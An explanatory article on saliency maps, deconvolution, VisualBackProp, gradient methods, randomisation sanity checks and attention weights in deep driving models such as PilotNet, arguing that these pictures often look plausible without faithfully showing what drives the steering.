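# Attention maps, deconvolution and social attention as explanations of deep driving models, and why they are ambiguous

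## Deep driving models and what an explanation of them should tell

A deep driving model is a neural network with many layers that turns sensor readings into a driving decision or a forecast of what nearby traffic will do. Engineers don't write its rules. Instead, training on recorded driving sets millions of internal numbers, called parameters, and nobody can tell from these why the car braked at a given moment. A very common way to explain such models is the saliency map, a picture that marks parts of the input by their supposed importance to the output. Deconvolution makes such a picture by projecting activity in the network's deeper layers back to image size. A visual attention map shows, on top of the camera image, the numbers by which the model scaled each part of it. Social attention does the same for other road users, often with lines of varying thickness drawn to the vehicles around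 the car. These pictures are easy to look at but harder to interpret, because a bright patch on a pedestrian is compatible with several accounts of what the model does with the pedestrian.

### What the models compute

An end-to-end driving model is one trained network that maps sensor input to steering, acceleration or a planned path. The simplest kind, of which NVIDIA's PilotNet is the best-known example, takes a frame from the front camera and outputs a steering command. It is trained on recordings of people driving, in which each frame is paired with the driver's steering at that moment. Training adjusts the parameters until the network's steering comes close to the driver's, and it rewards this match regardless of what in the image produces it. Zablocki (2025), in *Explaining vision-based driving models*, lists this gap between training objectives and real-world goals among the reasons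 for wanting explanations, along with the impossibility of testing every situation.

Most of the computation in a steering network happens in convolutional layers. Each layer has a set of small filters, which are grids of perhaps five by five learned numbers. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the filter's numbers by the pixel values underneath and adds up the products. It then usually sets negative sums to zero. The result is called an activation, and it is large where the patch of image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant, and small or zero elsewhere. The grid of activations from one filter is a feature map. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps instead of to pixels, so an activation deep in the network depends on a wide patch of the original image. The last layers reduce the final feature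 maps to a single steering value. That value doesn't show which parts of the image produced it, so anyone who wants to find out has to work backwards.

A trajectory predictor instead forecasts where a chosen road user will move in the next few seconds. Its input is usually the recent positions of that road user and of the other agents in the scene (moving road users such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians), often with a map of the lanes. The correct answer again comes from the recording, which shows the path that the road user went on to take. The ego vehicle, which the model drives or plans for, needs such forecasts to avoid places where others are about to be.

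Many current end-to-end models plan by scoring candidate paths and picking the best. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) describes three of them. Hydra-MDP scores the entries of a fixed vocabulary of paths. GTRS builds on it and generates further paths with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a usable sample by repeated small corrections. iPad starts from a small set of proposals and refines them over several rounds, concentrating its computation on the regions relevant to each proposal. These models typically compute a score by combining similarity to the recorded human drive, penalties for collisions, for leaving the drivable area and for ignoring traffic lights, and a term for progress. Explaining why the car stopped therefore means explaining why one path scored higher than another, and on which part of the score.

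The other family that stands out in 2025 and 2026 is the vision-language-action model, which applies a language model to driving and can output text along with a path. *What Do They See?* (2026) cites OpenDriveVLA, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1, among others. Some of these models give a reason for each manoeuvre, in a format that *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) describes as short text fields for the action, its target and the reason. The stated reason may be an introspective explanation, grounded in what the model computed, or a rationalisation that merely fits the manoeuvre.

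### Attention weights and the label "post hoc"

Attention came into neural networks from machine translation. Earlier translation networks squeezed a whole sentence into one vector of fixed length, and their quality fell as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a separate vector for each source word and let the network compute afresh, for every word of the translation, how much of each to use. The general form is short. The model computes a score s_i for each of n inputs, turns the scores into attention weights a_i, and uses the weights to scale the inputs' feature vectors v_i, called values:

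```
a_i    = exp(s_i) / sum_j exp(s_j)
output = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + ... + a_n v_n
```

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In a driving model, the values may belong to locations in the camera image, which yields an attention map, or to other agents, which yields social attention. Some models keep the scaled values side by side instead of adding them, but the weights work the same way.

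Attention weights always sum to one, so if one input's weight rises, the combined weight of the others must fall, even if nothing about them has changed. If a scene contains two other cars and neither matters, at least one of them still gets a weight of half or more. A thick line to a neighbouring car may therefore mean only that the alternatives scored lower.

People usually call all these pictures post hoc explanations, meaning accounts of a model's output that someone produces or reads off after training. Deconvolution fits this definition well, because someone runs a frame through a finished network and computes a picture that has no effect on the steering. Attention weights fit less well, because the model needs them to produce its output, and only the reading of them as an explanation comes afterwards. Bahdanau and colleagues, for example, trained their translator first and then plotted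 its weights for four sentences. They found that the weights agreed well with intuition, as when the plot showed the word order reversing between "European Economic Area" and "zone économique européenne". That agreement is a judgment about how the weights look to a person who knows both languages, and the plots don't show whether other weights would have changed the translation.

The driving literature has not settled on a label for attention either. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024), a systematic review of 84 papers, distinguishes post hoc methods, which run after the decision, from "ante-hoc" methods, which draw directly on information represented in the decision process. By its definition, a purely neural system cannot be ante-hoc. Yet its table lists many neural attention models as ante-hoc, gives different labels to two trajectory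 predictors with similar attention methods, and labels one scene-understanding model ante-hoc although the text describes its attention layer as post hoc. The confusion is understandable, since the weights are computed during the decision and interpreted afterwards, but it can make attention maps seem more credible as explanations than the evidence warrants. Even when the model really did assign a weight of 0.67 to a car, the claim that the car was the reason for braking needs separate evidence.

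### Where the evidence lies, whether it counts and what it means

Suppose a model brakes behind a car that has stopped at a red light, and a saliency map highlights the car. The map suggests that the model's evidence lies in the part of the input showing the car, not the traffic light or the kerb.

Whether that evidence influences the output is a separate question. Influence is how much the output changes when we change one input and hold the rest fixed. If f(x) is the braking command for the original image and f(x') is the command for the same image with the car painted out, the car's influence is the difference between the two. Painting out the car is an intervention, a deliberate change made to see its effect. The measured influence depends somewhat on what replaces the car (plain road, say, or a grey patch), but the original map does not show it. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn against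 confusing importance with causality because one can often alter the importance values without affecting the prediction.

Even when a car has a large, measured influence on the model's output, it can be unclear what that dependence means. The model might be responding to the car's distance, its brake lights or just a dark shape of a certain size. The map also doesn't show the direction of the influence, since it can be equally bright for a car that raises the braking command and for one that lowers it. Nor does it show why the model depends on the car. In recorded traffic, stopped cars and red lights tend to occur together, so a model can match the human drivers it learned from quite well by braking for stopped cars and ignoring the light. This would be a spurious dependence, which is reliance on an input that goes with the right action in the training data but does not cause it. Such a model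 could fail to brake at a red light when the ego vehicle is first in line at the junction.

The red light in this example is a cause in the scene, meaning something in the traffic situation that makes an action right or makes a human driver take it. A cause in the scene may have no influence on the output, and the reverse can also happen. People in the car find it hard to notice either mismatch. MIT News's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026) describes road tests on a private track in which a robotaxi consistently stopped as it approached a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist, but the planner was not properly configured to detect it and had chosen a path that would have led to a collision. A separate emergency braking procedure stopped the car. An earlier version of the same study, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues'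 *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), includes a case that works the other way round. The driver blamed a traffic cone for a stop, but the car still stopped after the cone was gone. A picture that highlighted the cyclist or the cone would have seemed to confirm the driver's mistaken explanation.

This danger is the reason for distinguishing faithful explanations from plausible ones. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Kuznietsov and colleagues apply the distinction to attention weights, which can be plausible without being faithful and so can lead people to rely on a system too much or too little. Zablocki is harsher on maps of important inputs in general. One slide calls them "not always faithful", and the closing comparison marks them as unfaithful. The milder wording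 is easier to defend, since a map can be faithful about where the important inputs are. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. A map that highlights a patch of sky looks wrong, but if the model really does steer by the sky, the map is especially useful to an engineer because it reveals this.

### Who asks, and what they get

In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) define an explanation as information presented intelligibly "as a reason or part of a reason" for an outcome. By that definition, a bright region in a heatmap is at most part of a reason. How much more is needed depends on the audience, which they divide into end users, technical groups, and regulators together with insurers.

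Passengers and safety drivers mostly need to predict what the vehicle will do. A safety driver who knows that the planner does not respond to cyclists can slow down or take over earlier. For this, they only need to be told what influences the output, in plain words and early enough to act. Developers need more detail, because the right repair depends on which property of the input the model responds to. Varying the brake lights in new training data makes sense if the model responds to brake lights, but would be wasted effort if it responds to dark shapes.

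Omeiza and colleagues use the "Molly problem", a case posed by the International Telecommunication Union, to illustrate what investigators need from an explanation. A girl called Molly is crossing the road alone when an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits her, and there are no witnesses. The investigators need to know what the vehicle registered and which rules and signs it acted on. Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* that consumers and regulators want to find out whether a bad decision by the car caused the accident.

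Regulators and safety assessors need evidence that holds beyond a single frame. Priyadershi and colleagues, all at NVIDIA, derived 19 criteria for such evidence from four publications on vehicle and machine-learning safety. The criteria range from identifying hazards to investigating incidents, which requires locating the fault and telling a root cause from a symptom. They then scored six kinds of explanation on whether the form of the output could meet each criterion. Grad-CAM, a widely used method of drawing heat maps over an image, met two of the 19, met three in part and failed 14. The researchers did the scoring themselves, and they read "cause" in the standards as something that only an intervention can establish. They concede that the other methods would score better under other readings. They also could not run Grad-CAM on the vision-language-action model they tested, because its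 architecture does not allow it.

Even so, they remain very common. The largest class in the review by Kuznietsov and colleagues, with about 35 works, consists of models that output extra information as they run, mainly heat maps and attention weights. The overwhelming majority of the planners and predictors in that class rely on attention, and none of the works in the class included a study with users. The review's search dates from September 2023, but in 2026 Motzkus and Bernhard still describe saliency methods as widely used because they are simple. They object that these methods show only where a model focuses and tend to bring out just the most prominent factor. Researchers still present new models as explainable because they use attention, as the full title of *An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model* (2026), which ends in "Explainable Autonomous Driving", suggests.

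## Deconvolution and backward projection in steering networks

Several methods work backwards through a trained steering network to draw a picture the size of the input image. Some start partway through the network rather than at the steering value. Deconvolution starts from a single activation, and NVIDIA's method for PilotNet starts from the last convolutional layer. The resulting pictures cannot reflect what the later layers do, which limits how much they can explain about the steering.

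### How deconvolution works

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, introduced the technique to find out what the inner layers of image classifiers respond to. Besides filters, their networks contain max-pooling, a step that divides a feature map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. Pooling discards the positions of these values, so the method has to save them on the way up. It works as follows:

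1. Run the image through the network and record where the largest value in each pooling block was. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Pick one activation in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back at the position in its switch and fill the rest of the block with zeros. If pooling reduced (1, 4) to 4, unpooling turns the 4 into (0, 4).
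4. Rectify: set negative values to zero, because the network's own activations are never negative either.
5. Apply the transposed filters, which are the learned filters flipped vertically and horizontally. In effect, each remaining value stamps a copy of its filter's pattern onto the layer below, scaled by the value, and overlapping stamps add up.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the projection reaches the pixels.

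The result looks like a small piece of the original image and shows the structure that excited the chosen activation. For example, the image patches that most excited one feature map in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map was responding to grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus also checked their deconvolution projections by sliding a grey square across test images. Activity in the feature map fell sharply when the square covered the structure shown in the projection, so the projection correctly showed what the feature map responded to. But even a correct projection can point to the wrong part of the image if we read it as an explanation of the classifier's output. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the fifth layer was some text on the car, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, the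 strongest feature responded to faces, while the output depended on a dog.

The procedure is close to computing a gradient, which gives the rate at which a chosen value in the network changes as each pixel changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) works through the two calculations layer by layer. The filtering and unpooling steps match, and the difference lies in rectification. A gradient passes through wherever the forward activation was positive. Deconvolution instead lets a signal through wherever the backward signal itself is positive. Guided backpropagation, a variant from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), requires both. With made-up numbers for four positions:

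| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward activation | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Backward signal from above | −1 | 4 | 5 | −2 |
| Gradient keeps | −1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Deconvolution keeps | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation keeps | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both discard the −1 at the first position, where a stronger activation would have lowered the value under study. *Striving for Simplicity* reports that deconvolution also does not always work well in networks without max-pooling, which have no switches. PilotNet does no pooling and instead shrinks its feature maps by moving some filters two pixels at a time (a stride of two).

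### Filter responses in DeepDriving

In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) trained a network on 12 hours of human driving in a racing game. The network estimated 13 quantities, such as the car's angle to the road and the distance to the car ahead, and a hand-written controller used them to compute the steering. To visualize the network, they drew response maps, which show the highest value that any filter in the fourth convolutional layer produced at each position. This involves no backward projection. For each of 4,096 units in a later layer, they also averaged the 100 images, out of 21,100, that activated it most. The pictures highlighted nearby cars and lane markings. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (Kim and Canny, 2017) credits *DeepDriving* with deconvolution maps and says it noted spurious input features, but *DeepDriving*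 mentions no such features.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to "look" at nearby cars when estimating distances. The response maps show only that some filter responded to the cars. A fifth convolutional layer and four more layers follow, and any of these could discard that response. The map also keeps only the highest value, so we can't tell which filter responded or, therefore, what about the car triggered it.

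In the same paper, Chen and colleagues argue against networks that steer directly from the image, because the recorded steering angle might be too weak a training signal to force a network to learn which parts of the image matter. NVIDIA trained PilotNet on this signal, and its researchers used saliency maps to argue that the network had still learned which parts matter.

### NVIDIA's mask for PilotNet

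Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, wanted a debugging tool that was fast enough to run while the car was driving. Their method carries activation values backwards instead of gradients. It relies on the intuition that feature maps contain less and less irrelevant information as one moves deeper into a trained network. Deep maps are coarse, however, so the method combines them with the sharper maps of earlier layers. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*, applied it to PilotNet in these steps:

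1. Average the feature maps within each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the deepest averaged map to the size of the map below. This uses a deconvolution with the filter size and stride of the original layer, but all the weights are 1, so the enlargement contains nothing that the network learned.
3. Multiply the enlarged map, position by position, by the averaged map below.
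4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next averaged map, and continue down to image size.
5. Rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1, and lay it over the camera image as a mask.

One row of numbers is enough to see what the multiplication does. Suppose the filter is two positions wide and moves two positions at a time:

```
upper averaged map       2        0
enlarged with ones       2   2    0   0
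lower averaged map       1   3    5   1
product                  2   6    0   0
```

The 5, the strongest activation in the lower map, disappears because the upper map is zero there. The same mechanism can remove a sharp edge that deeper layers do not respond to. In one PilotNet image the mask highlights lane lines and the bases of cars but leaves out the nearly horizontal line of a crosswalk. On a road without markings it highlights parked cars, and in another image it highlights the grass at the roadside.

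The 2016 paper compares VisualBackProp with layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes the output value backwards over the inputs. On the same graphics card, VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds per mask and the older method took 24.6. The two methods produced very similar-looking masks, which was the main evidence for the masks' quality, since Bojarski and colleagues knew of no standard way to measure it.

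The initial averaging loses some information. If a layer has two feature maps, activations of 8 and 0 at one position give the same average as 4 and 4 at another, so the mask cannot show which features were present.

The map also depends on choices in the method. In *Deep Steering*, Chi and Mu (2017) add the layer's own averaged map back in after each multiplication. In the example above, this gives (2, 6, 0, 0) + (1, 3, 5, 1) = (3, 9, 5, 1), so the vanished activation returns as the second strongest even though the network hasn't changed. Their model also receives the previous speed, torque and wheel angle, which a mask over the image cannot show. When Chi and Mu removed these inputs, the steering error rose from 0.0637 to 0.0729.

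### The shift experiment

Masks that highlight lane lines are plausible but not necessarily faithful. Bojarski and colleagues (2017) therefore tested whether the highlighted regions control the steering. They divided each image into a salient part, where the mask exceeded a threshold, and the background. They widened the salient part by 30 pixels, an amount found by trial, because activations in deeper layers depend on wide patches of the image. Then they moved the salient part, the background or the whole image sideways by varying distances and recorded PilotNet's output, which is the inverse of the turning radius.

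They plotted the median change in steering over 200 images. Moving the salient part changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving only the background had a much smaller effect.

This intervention is much better evidence than the masks themselves. A sideways shift also suits the task, because a lane-keeping network should respond to the lane's position. The result makes it unlikely that PilotNet typically steers by something far from the highlighted regions.

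The test is weaker evidence of how precise the mask is. PilotNet's input image is only 66 pixels high, so if the widening took place at that resolution, a single salient pixel would grow into a block almost as tall as the image. The paper does not report how much of the image the widened regions covered, nor does it compare the mask with any other map. An edge detector, or a fixed band across the road ahead, might have done about as well after the same widening.

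All the salient objects also moved together, so the test cannot show how much of the effect came from a lane line and how much from a parked car. Measuring this would require changing one region at a time, as later work does by masking individual attended regions. A median over 200 images can also hide a minority of frames in which the background mattered a lot.

### The layers missing from the mask

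Another limit follows from the recipe alone. PilotNet's five convolutional layers feed three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives all the values from the layer before. If we write φ for the convolutional part and g for the rest, the network computes

```
steering = g(φ(x))
```

for an image x. The mask depends on x and on the activations inside φ, but g does not enter it anywhere. Replace g with −g, and the car steers right wherever it used to steer left, yet the mask stays the same down to the last pixel. Or replace g with a function that ignores one lane line's features entirely. The line then loses its influence on the steering and remains just as bright.

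The mask has no sign either, because rectified activations are never negative, and neither are their averages and products.

Bojarski and colleagues write that the fully connected layers are designed to work as the controller, but that end-to-end training leaves no hard boundary between feature extraction and control. The lack of a boundary is probably the best defence of the mask, because training adjusts all the layers together, so the convolutional layers may well learn to pass on mostly what the controller uses. The mask cannot show whether they have done so in a particular network.

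VisualBackProp also comes with a theoretical guarantee. The 2016 paper treats the network as a system of flows and defines a pixel's contribution by adding up all the paths P from the pixel X to the last convolutional layer. Let γ(X) be the pixel's value. For each connection e along a path, let w_e be its weight, and let a_e and b_e be the activation and the bias (a learned constant) of the unit it leads to. The contribution and the value that VisualBackProp computes are then:

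```
contribution(X)   = γ(X) · Σ_P Π_e [ w_e · a_e / (a_e + b_e) ]
VisualBackProp(X) = c · γ(X) · Σ_P Π_e a_e
```

Here Σ_P adds over paths, Π_e multiplies along a path, and c is a constant. The paths end at the last convolutional layer, so the guarantee does not cover the controller. Even up to that layer, the second formula omits the factor w_e / (a_e + b_e), which carries the sign of the weights. If a pixel leads to two units through weights of +1 and −1, and each unit has an activation of 2 and no bias, the pixel's contributions cancel to zero, but VisualBackProp adds 2 and 2.

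Bojarski and colleagues argue that the difference is small in practice when the filters are small, because there are few paths to add up. This argument isn't very convincing, since two paths are enough for opposite signs to cancel. They also leave open whether the two quantities rank the pixels in nearly the same order.

The shift test provides stronger evidence than the theory because it runs the whole network, including the controller. It suggests that in the trained PilotNet, the regions the convolutional layers emphasise roughly coincide with those the steering depends on. An engineer would need to repeat the test after retraining, since the two could stop matching without any visible change in the mask.

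In the 2016 paper, one network's steering was off by 20.74 degrees on a sharp turn, which Bojarski and colleagues connect with the poor visual cue in the mask. In other frames, the mask highlighted cars instead of lane markings, with errors from 0.72 to 7.72 degrees. A strange mask gives an engineer a place to start debugging. But if the fault lay in the controller, the mask could look sensible while the car steered off the road.

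### Gradient methods start from the output

Gradient methods bring the controller in, because the calculation begins at the output and passes through the fully connected layers first. Grad-CAM uses this to weight the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give its definition for a classifier with a class score S, which a steering value can replace:

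```
α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂S/∂A^k_ij
map = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)
```

The first line averages the gradient over the Z positions of a feature map. The result α_k is positive if stronger activations in that feature map would raise S. If S is steering to the right, the Grad-CAM map shows regions whose features increase steering to the right. Replacing g with −g reverses the sign of every α_k, so the Grad-CAM map then shows the regions that the final step had set to zero. Unlike VisualBackProp, Grad-CAM can therefore distinguish g from −g, although its map has only the resolution of the last convolutional layer.

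Integrated gradients works at the level of pixels. It compares the image x with a baseline x̄, usually an all-zero image, and averages the gradient over the images on a straight line between the two:

```
IG(x) = (x − x̄) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα
```

The values keep their sign, and they add up to the difference between the outputs for the image and for the baseline. For S = 3x₁ − 2x₂, with the input (1, 2) and a baseline of zeros, the values are 3 and −4, which add up to the output of −1. The values also depend on the baseline. If it is black, the factor (x − x̄) is zero for every black pixel, so the black parts of a car get no importance even if the model relies on them.

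### Randomisation tests

If someone scrambles what a network has learned and its saliency map stays the same, the map can't have been explaining what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea and ran them only on image classifiers. In the model parameter test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the map with the original at each stage. In the data test, they trained one network on correct labels and another on randomly shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared the two networks' maps for the same images.

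Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add detail. In the parameter test, the maps from both failed methods did not change, no matter how much of the network was random.

With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers were randomized, but the signs of the values were scrambled almost at once. A person looking only at the map's brightness would have missed this change.

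Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to an edge detector, which produces very similar images without a trained model. They attribute part of the resemblance to convolution itself. In a network with a single filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which neighbouring units are active. That pattern is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filter is random.

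They did not test deconvolution or VisualBackProp, but they cite a theoretical analysis by Nie, Zhang and Patel, which found that deconvolution and guided backpropagation both seem to partly recover the input image. For VisualBackProp on PilotNet, the first results of the parameter test can be predicted without an experiment. The test would randomize the three fully connected layers first, which would make the steering arbitrary but leave the mask unchanged. Once the test reached the convolutional layers, the mask would begin to change, but some of the image's edges would probably still be visible because the averaged maps from the lowest layers remain in the product.

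Later work has weakened the verdict on guided backpropagation. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the original test images mostly contained one centred object. Maps from a trained network and a random one may both highlight that object because nothing else is there, a reason unrelated to the saliency method. So they built tasks with several objects. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network and both halves in a random one, so it passed. These tasks are closer to driving than the original test because road scenes are usually crowded, but Yona and Greenfeld tested only classifiers.

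Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the randomisation test. It scores maps higher the more they change, which gives noisy gradient maps an advantage, because a map of pure noise changes completely every time. We should also expect the maps before and after randomisation to be somewhat similar, because randomising the upper layers, g, leaves the lower layers, φ, intact. If φ does not respond to the surface of a lake, no g can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark both times.

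Binder and colleagues also blurred image regions in order of importance and measured how far the classifier's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation did substantially better on this test than plain gradients or integrated gradients, which reverses the ranking from the randomisation test. This gives VisualBackProp some indirect support, because its masks resemble those of layer-wise relevance propagation.

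It doesn't solve the problem of the missing controller, however. The argument about the lake shows only that the mask must stay dark where the image doesn't affect φ's output. Parts of the image that do affect φ's output may still have no effect on g's, and a map that explains the steering should be able to go dark there, which VisualBackProp's mask can't do.

The original test is still used. The 2024 review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* repeats the conclusion that guided backpropagation is independent of the model's parameters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the layer-by-layer test to its own saliency maps and takes the low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation as a sign that they show what the model sees. Given Binder and colleagues' result, low similarity alone is rather weak evidence for that, since noise would also produce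 it.

### Integrated gradients on PilotNet in 2025

Researchers still study PilotNet and its saliency maps. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) adapted the network from American roads to Australian highways, where traffic keeps to the left. They trained four versions on American images, either as recorded or mirrored, and trained two of them further on Australian images. They then used integrated gradients to measure how much of the saliency fell to the left of the lane, within it and to its right. They measured steering error as the mean squared error on Australian roads.

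| Training | Left (%) | Centre (%) | Right (%) | Steering error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 25.3 | 42.2 | 32.5 | 343.59 |
| Mirrored American | 74.97 | 21 | 4.42 | 930.03 |
| American, then Australian | 41.16 | 48.46 | 10.3 | 4.17 |
| Mirrored American, then Australian | 53.35 | 27 | 19.2 | 3.51 |

Mehraban and colleagues regard a leftward shift of saliency as a sign of adaptation, and the best network does have more saliency on the left than the network trained only on unmirrored American images. But the network trained only on mirrored images has by far the most saliency on the left, and it steers worst. When they repeated the experiment with ResNet, a deeper network, the mirrored-only version again had the most saliency on the left and the largest error. They suggest that the mirrored-only network may rely on the wrong features on that side, such as mirrored signs. The percentages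 can't confirm this, because they show only where the saliency lies, not which features produced it.

For part of the analysis, Mehraban and colleagues also cut out the sky, trees and surrounding objects as irrelevant, although all four networks had some saliency there. This makes parts of the road easier to compare, but it removes the areas where a spurious dependence on the background would have been easiest to notice.

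## Visual attention over the camera image

Unlike VisualBackProp's mask, attention weights affect the steering, because they scale the features of each image region before later layers receive them. Readers may therefore interpret an attention map as a filter that let the bright regions through and kept the dark ones out. The standard example in driving is the steering network that Kim and Canny published in 2017.

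### How Kim and Canny's network steers

The input is a camera frame of 80 by 160 pixels. Five convolutional layers, modelled on PilotNet's, turn it into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, with a feature vector of 64 numbers for each cell. The network also has a memory, a component known as an LSTM, which carries a list of numbers (its state) from one frame to the next. For every frame, the network then takes these steps:

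1. A small scoring network takes one cell's feature vector x_i and the memory state h from the previous frame, and computes a score. It does this for all 200 cells.
2. The exponential formula from the first section, known as softmax, turns the scores into weights a_i that sum to one.
3. The network multiplies each cell's vector by its weight and joins the 200 results end to end, which gives 12,800 numbers.
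4. It multiplies all of these by a single number β between 0 and 1, which it computes from the memory state.
5. It updates the memory and predicts the turn from the joined vector and the new state.

```
a    = softmax(f(x_1, h), f(x_2, h), ..., f(x_200, h))
y    = β · [a_1 x_1, a_2 x_2, ..., a_200 x_200]
turn = f_out(y, h_new)
```

Earlier attention models added up the weighted vectors in step 3, which would leave only 64 numbers here. Kim and Canny found that joining them instead made the steering significantly more accurate. This is plausible, since a sum does not preserve which side of the image a lane marking was on. To draw the map, they enlarge the grid of weights eightfold and blur it, so the map's smooth outlines come from the blurring.

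They compared the network with two others that have no attention. One uses fully connected layers in place of attention and memory, as PilotNet does. The other keeps the memory and drops only the attention, so it is the closer comparison. These are the mean steering errors in degrees on test recordings from three sources, with λ standing for a training setting explained below:

| Recordings | No attention, no memory | No attention, memory | Attention, λ = 0 | Attention, λ = 10 | Attention, λ = 20 |
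|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma.ai | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.52 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Hyundai | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.18 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| Udacity | 4.12 | 4.15 | 4.15 | 4.17 | 4.19 |

Attention improved accuracy on the Hyundai recordings, but these cover only about an hour of highway driving. It made little difference on the other two datasets. Kim and Canny report no repeated training runs, so differences of a few hundredths of a degree may be due to chance. Their conclusion that attention does not reduce accuracy seems fair for these networks.

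However, equally accurate networks may use different parts of the image. The attention map explains only the network that contains the attention layer, so an engineer who already has a PilotNet in the car would have to replace it with a network that has an attention layer to get such a map.

### What the penalty coefficient changes

Kim and Canny added a penalty to the training objective to make the network attend to more of the image over a sequence of 20 frames. The coefficient λ sets its strength. If a_{t,i} is the weight of cell i in frame t, the paper gives the penalty as

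```
λ · Σ_i (1 − Σ_t a_{t,i})
```

As printed, this formula cannot affect training, because the weights in each frame sum to one and the total is always 200 − 20 = 180, wherever the attention falls. The code presumably squares the bracket, as the image-captioning model that the idea comes from does. With the square, the penalty is 560λ if all the weight stays on one cell for 20 frames, 180λ if it moves to a new cell in every frame, and 162λ if it is spread evenly.

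They trained networks with λ at 0, 10 and 20. In the example frames, the attention covers wider parts of the image as λ rises, while the steering error on Comma.ai is 2.52, 2.56 and 2.44 degrees, respectively. An engineer can therefore make the map narrow or wide by changing a setting that has nothing to do with traffic, and the steering error gives hardly any reason to prefer either map.

All three maps may still be right, because the networks were trained separately and each may depend on the regions that its own map highlights. A car can keep its lane by following the left line, the right line or the guardrail, since all three usually run parallel. Showing that the attention weights are unimportant in a particular network would require changing them while keeping that network's parameters fixed.

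We also don't know how much the maps would differ between two networks trained with the same λ but different random starting values. If the code did use the printed formula, the comparison shows only this difference.

### What a dark region can still contribute

Kim and Canny argue that attention directly identifies areas that "did not affect network output", because low weights masked them out. They are more careful about bright regions, since the network may give weight to bushes where road signs often stand and leave later layers to determine whether a sign is there. They therefore apply a masking step after the attention map to remove regions that have no effect on the output, but dark regions need similar caution.

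A softmax weight is never exactly zero, and a small weight need not mean a small effect. The network joins the weighted vectors end to end, which improved the steering but made the weights harder to interpret, because the next layer has separate parameters for every cell. Suppose a feature has the value 5 in two cells. One cell has a weight of 0.5, and the next layer multiplies the result by 0.4. The other has a weight of 0.005, and the next layer multiplies the result by 40. Both cells contribute 1. If the network added the vectors up instead, all cells would share the same later parameters, so a larger parameter couldn't offset one cell's small weight.

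A dark cell also depends on more of the image than its square in the map suggests. Kim and Canny do not list the strides of their layers, but with PilotNet's filters and strides, each cell depends on a patch 61 pixels wide and high, and the centres of neighbouring patches are only 8 pixels apart. In an image 80 pixels high, a pixel near the middle would feed into dozens of cells. Pixels at the edge of a patch usually count for less than those at its centre, but a pedestrian in a dark cell's square can still affect the output through a bright neighbouring cell.

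Information can also reach the prediction through the memory. Its starting state is computed from the unweighted average of all 200 cells in the first frame, and it then carries information from earlier frames. A car that had a high weight half a second ago can therefore still affect the turn after its cell goes dark on the map. The map also leaves out β. If β falls from 1 to 0.1, the current frame's features enter the prediction at a tenth of their strength, but the map looks the same.

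Even a very low weight depends on what the cell contains. An empty crossing may get a low score, but a pedestrian stepping onto it would raise that score and lower the weight of every other cell. In that case, the car keeps going partly because the crossing is empty, even though the map shows the crossing as dark.

Like VisualBackProp's mask, the attention map does not account for the final layer, here f_out, so it cannot show whether a region pushes the steering left or right.

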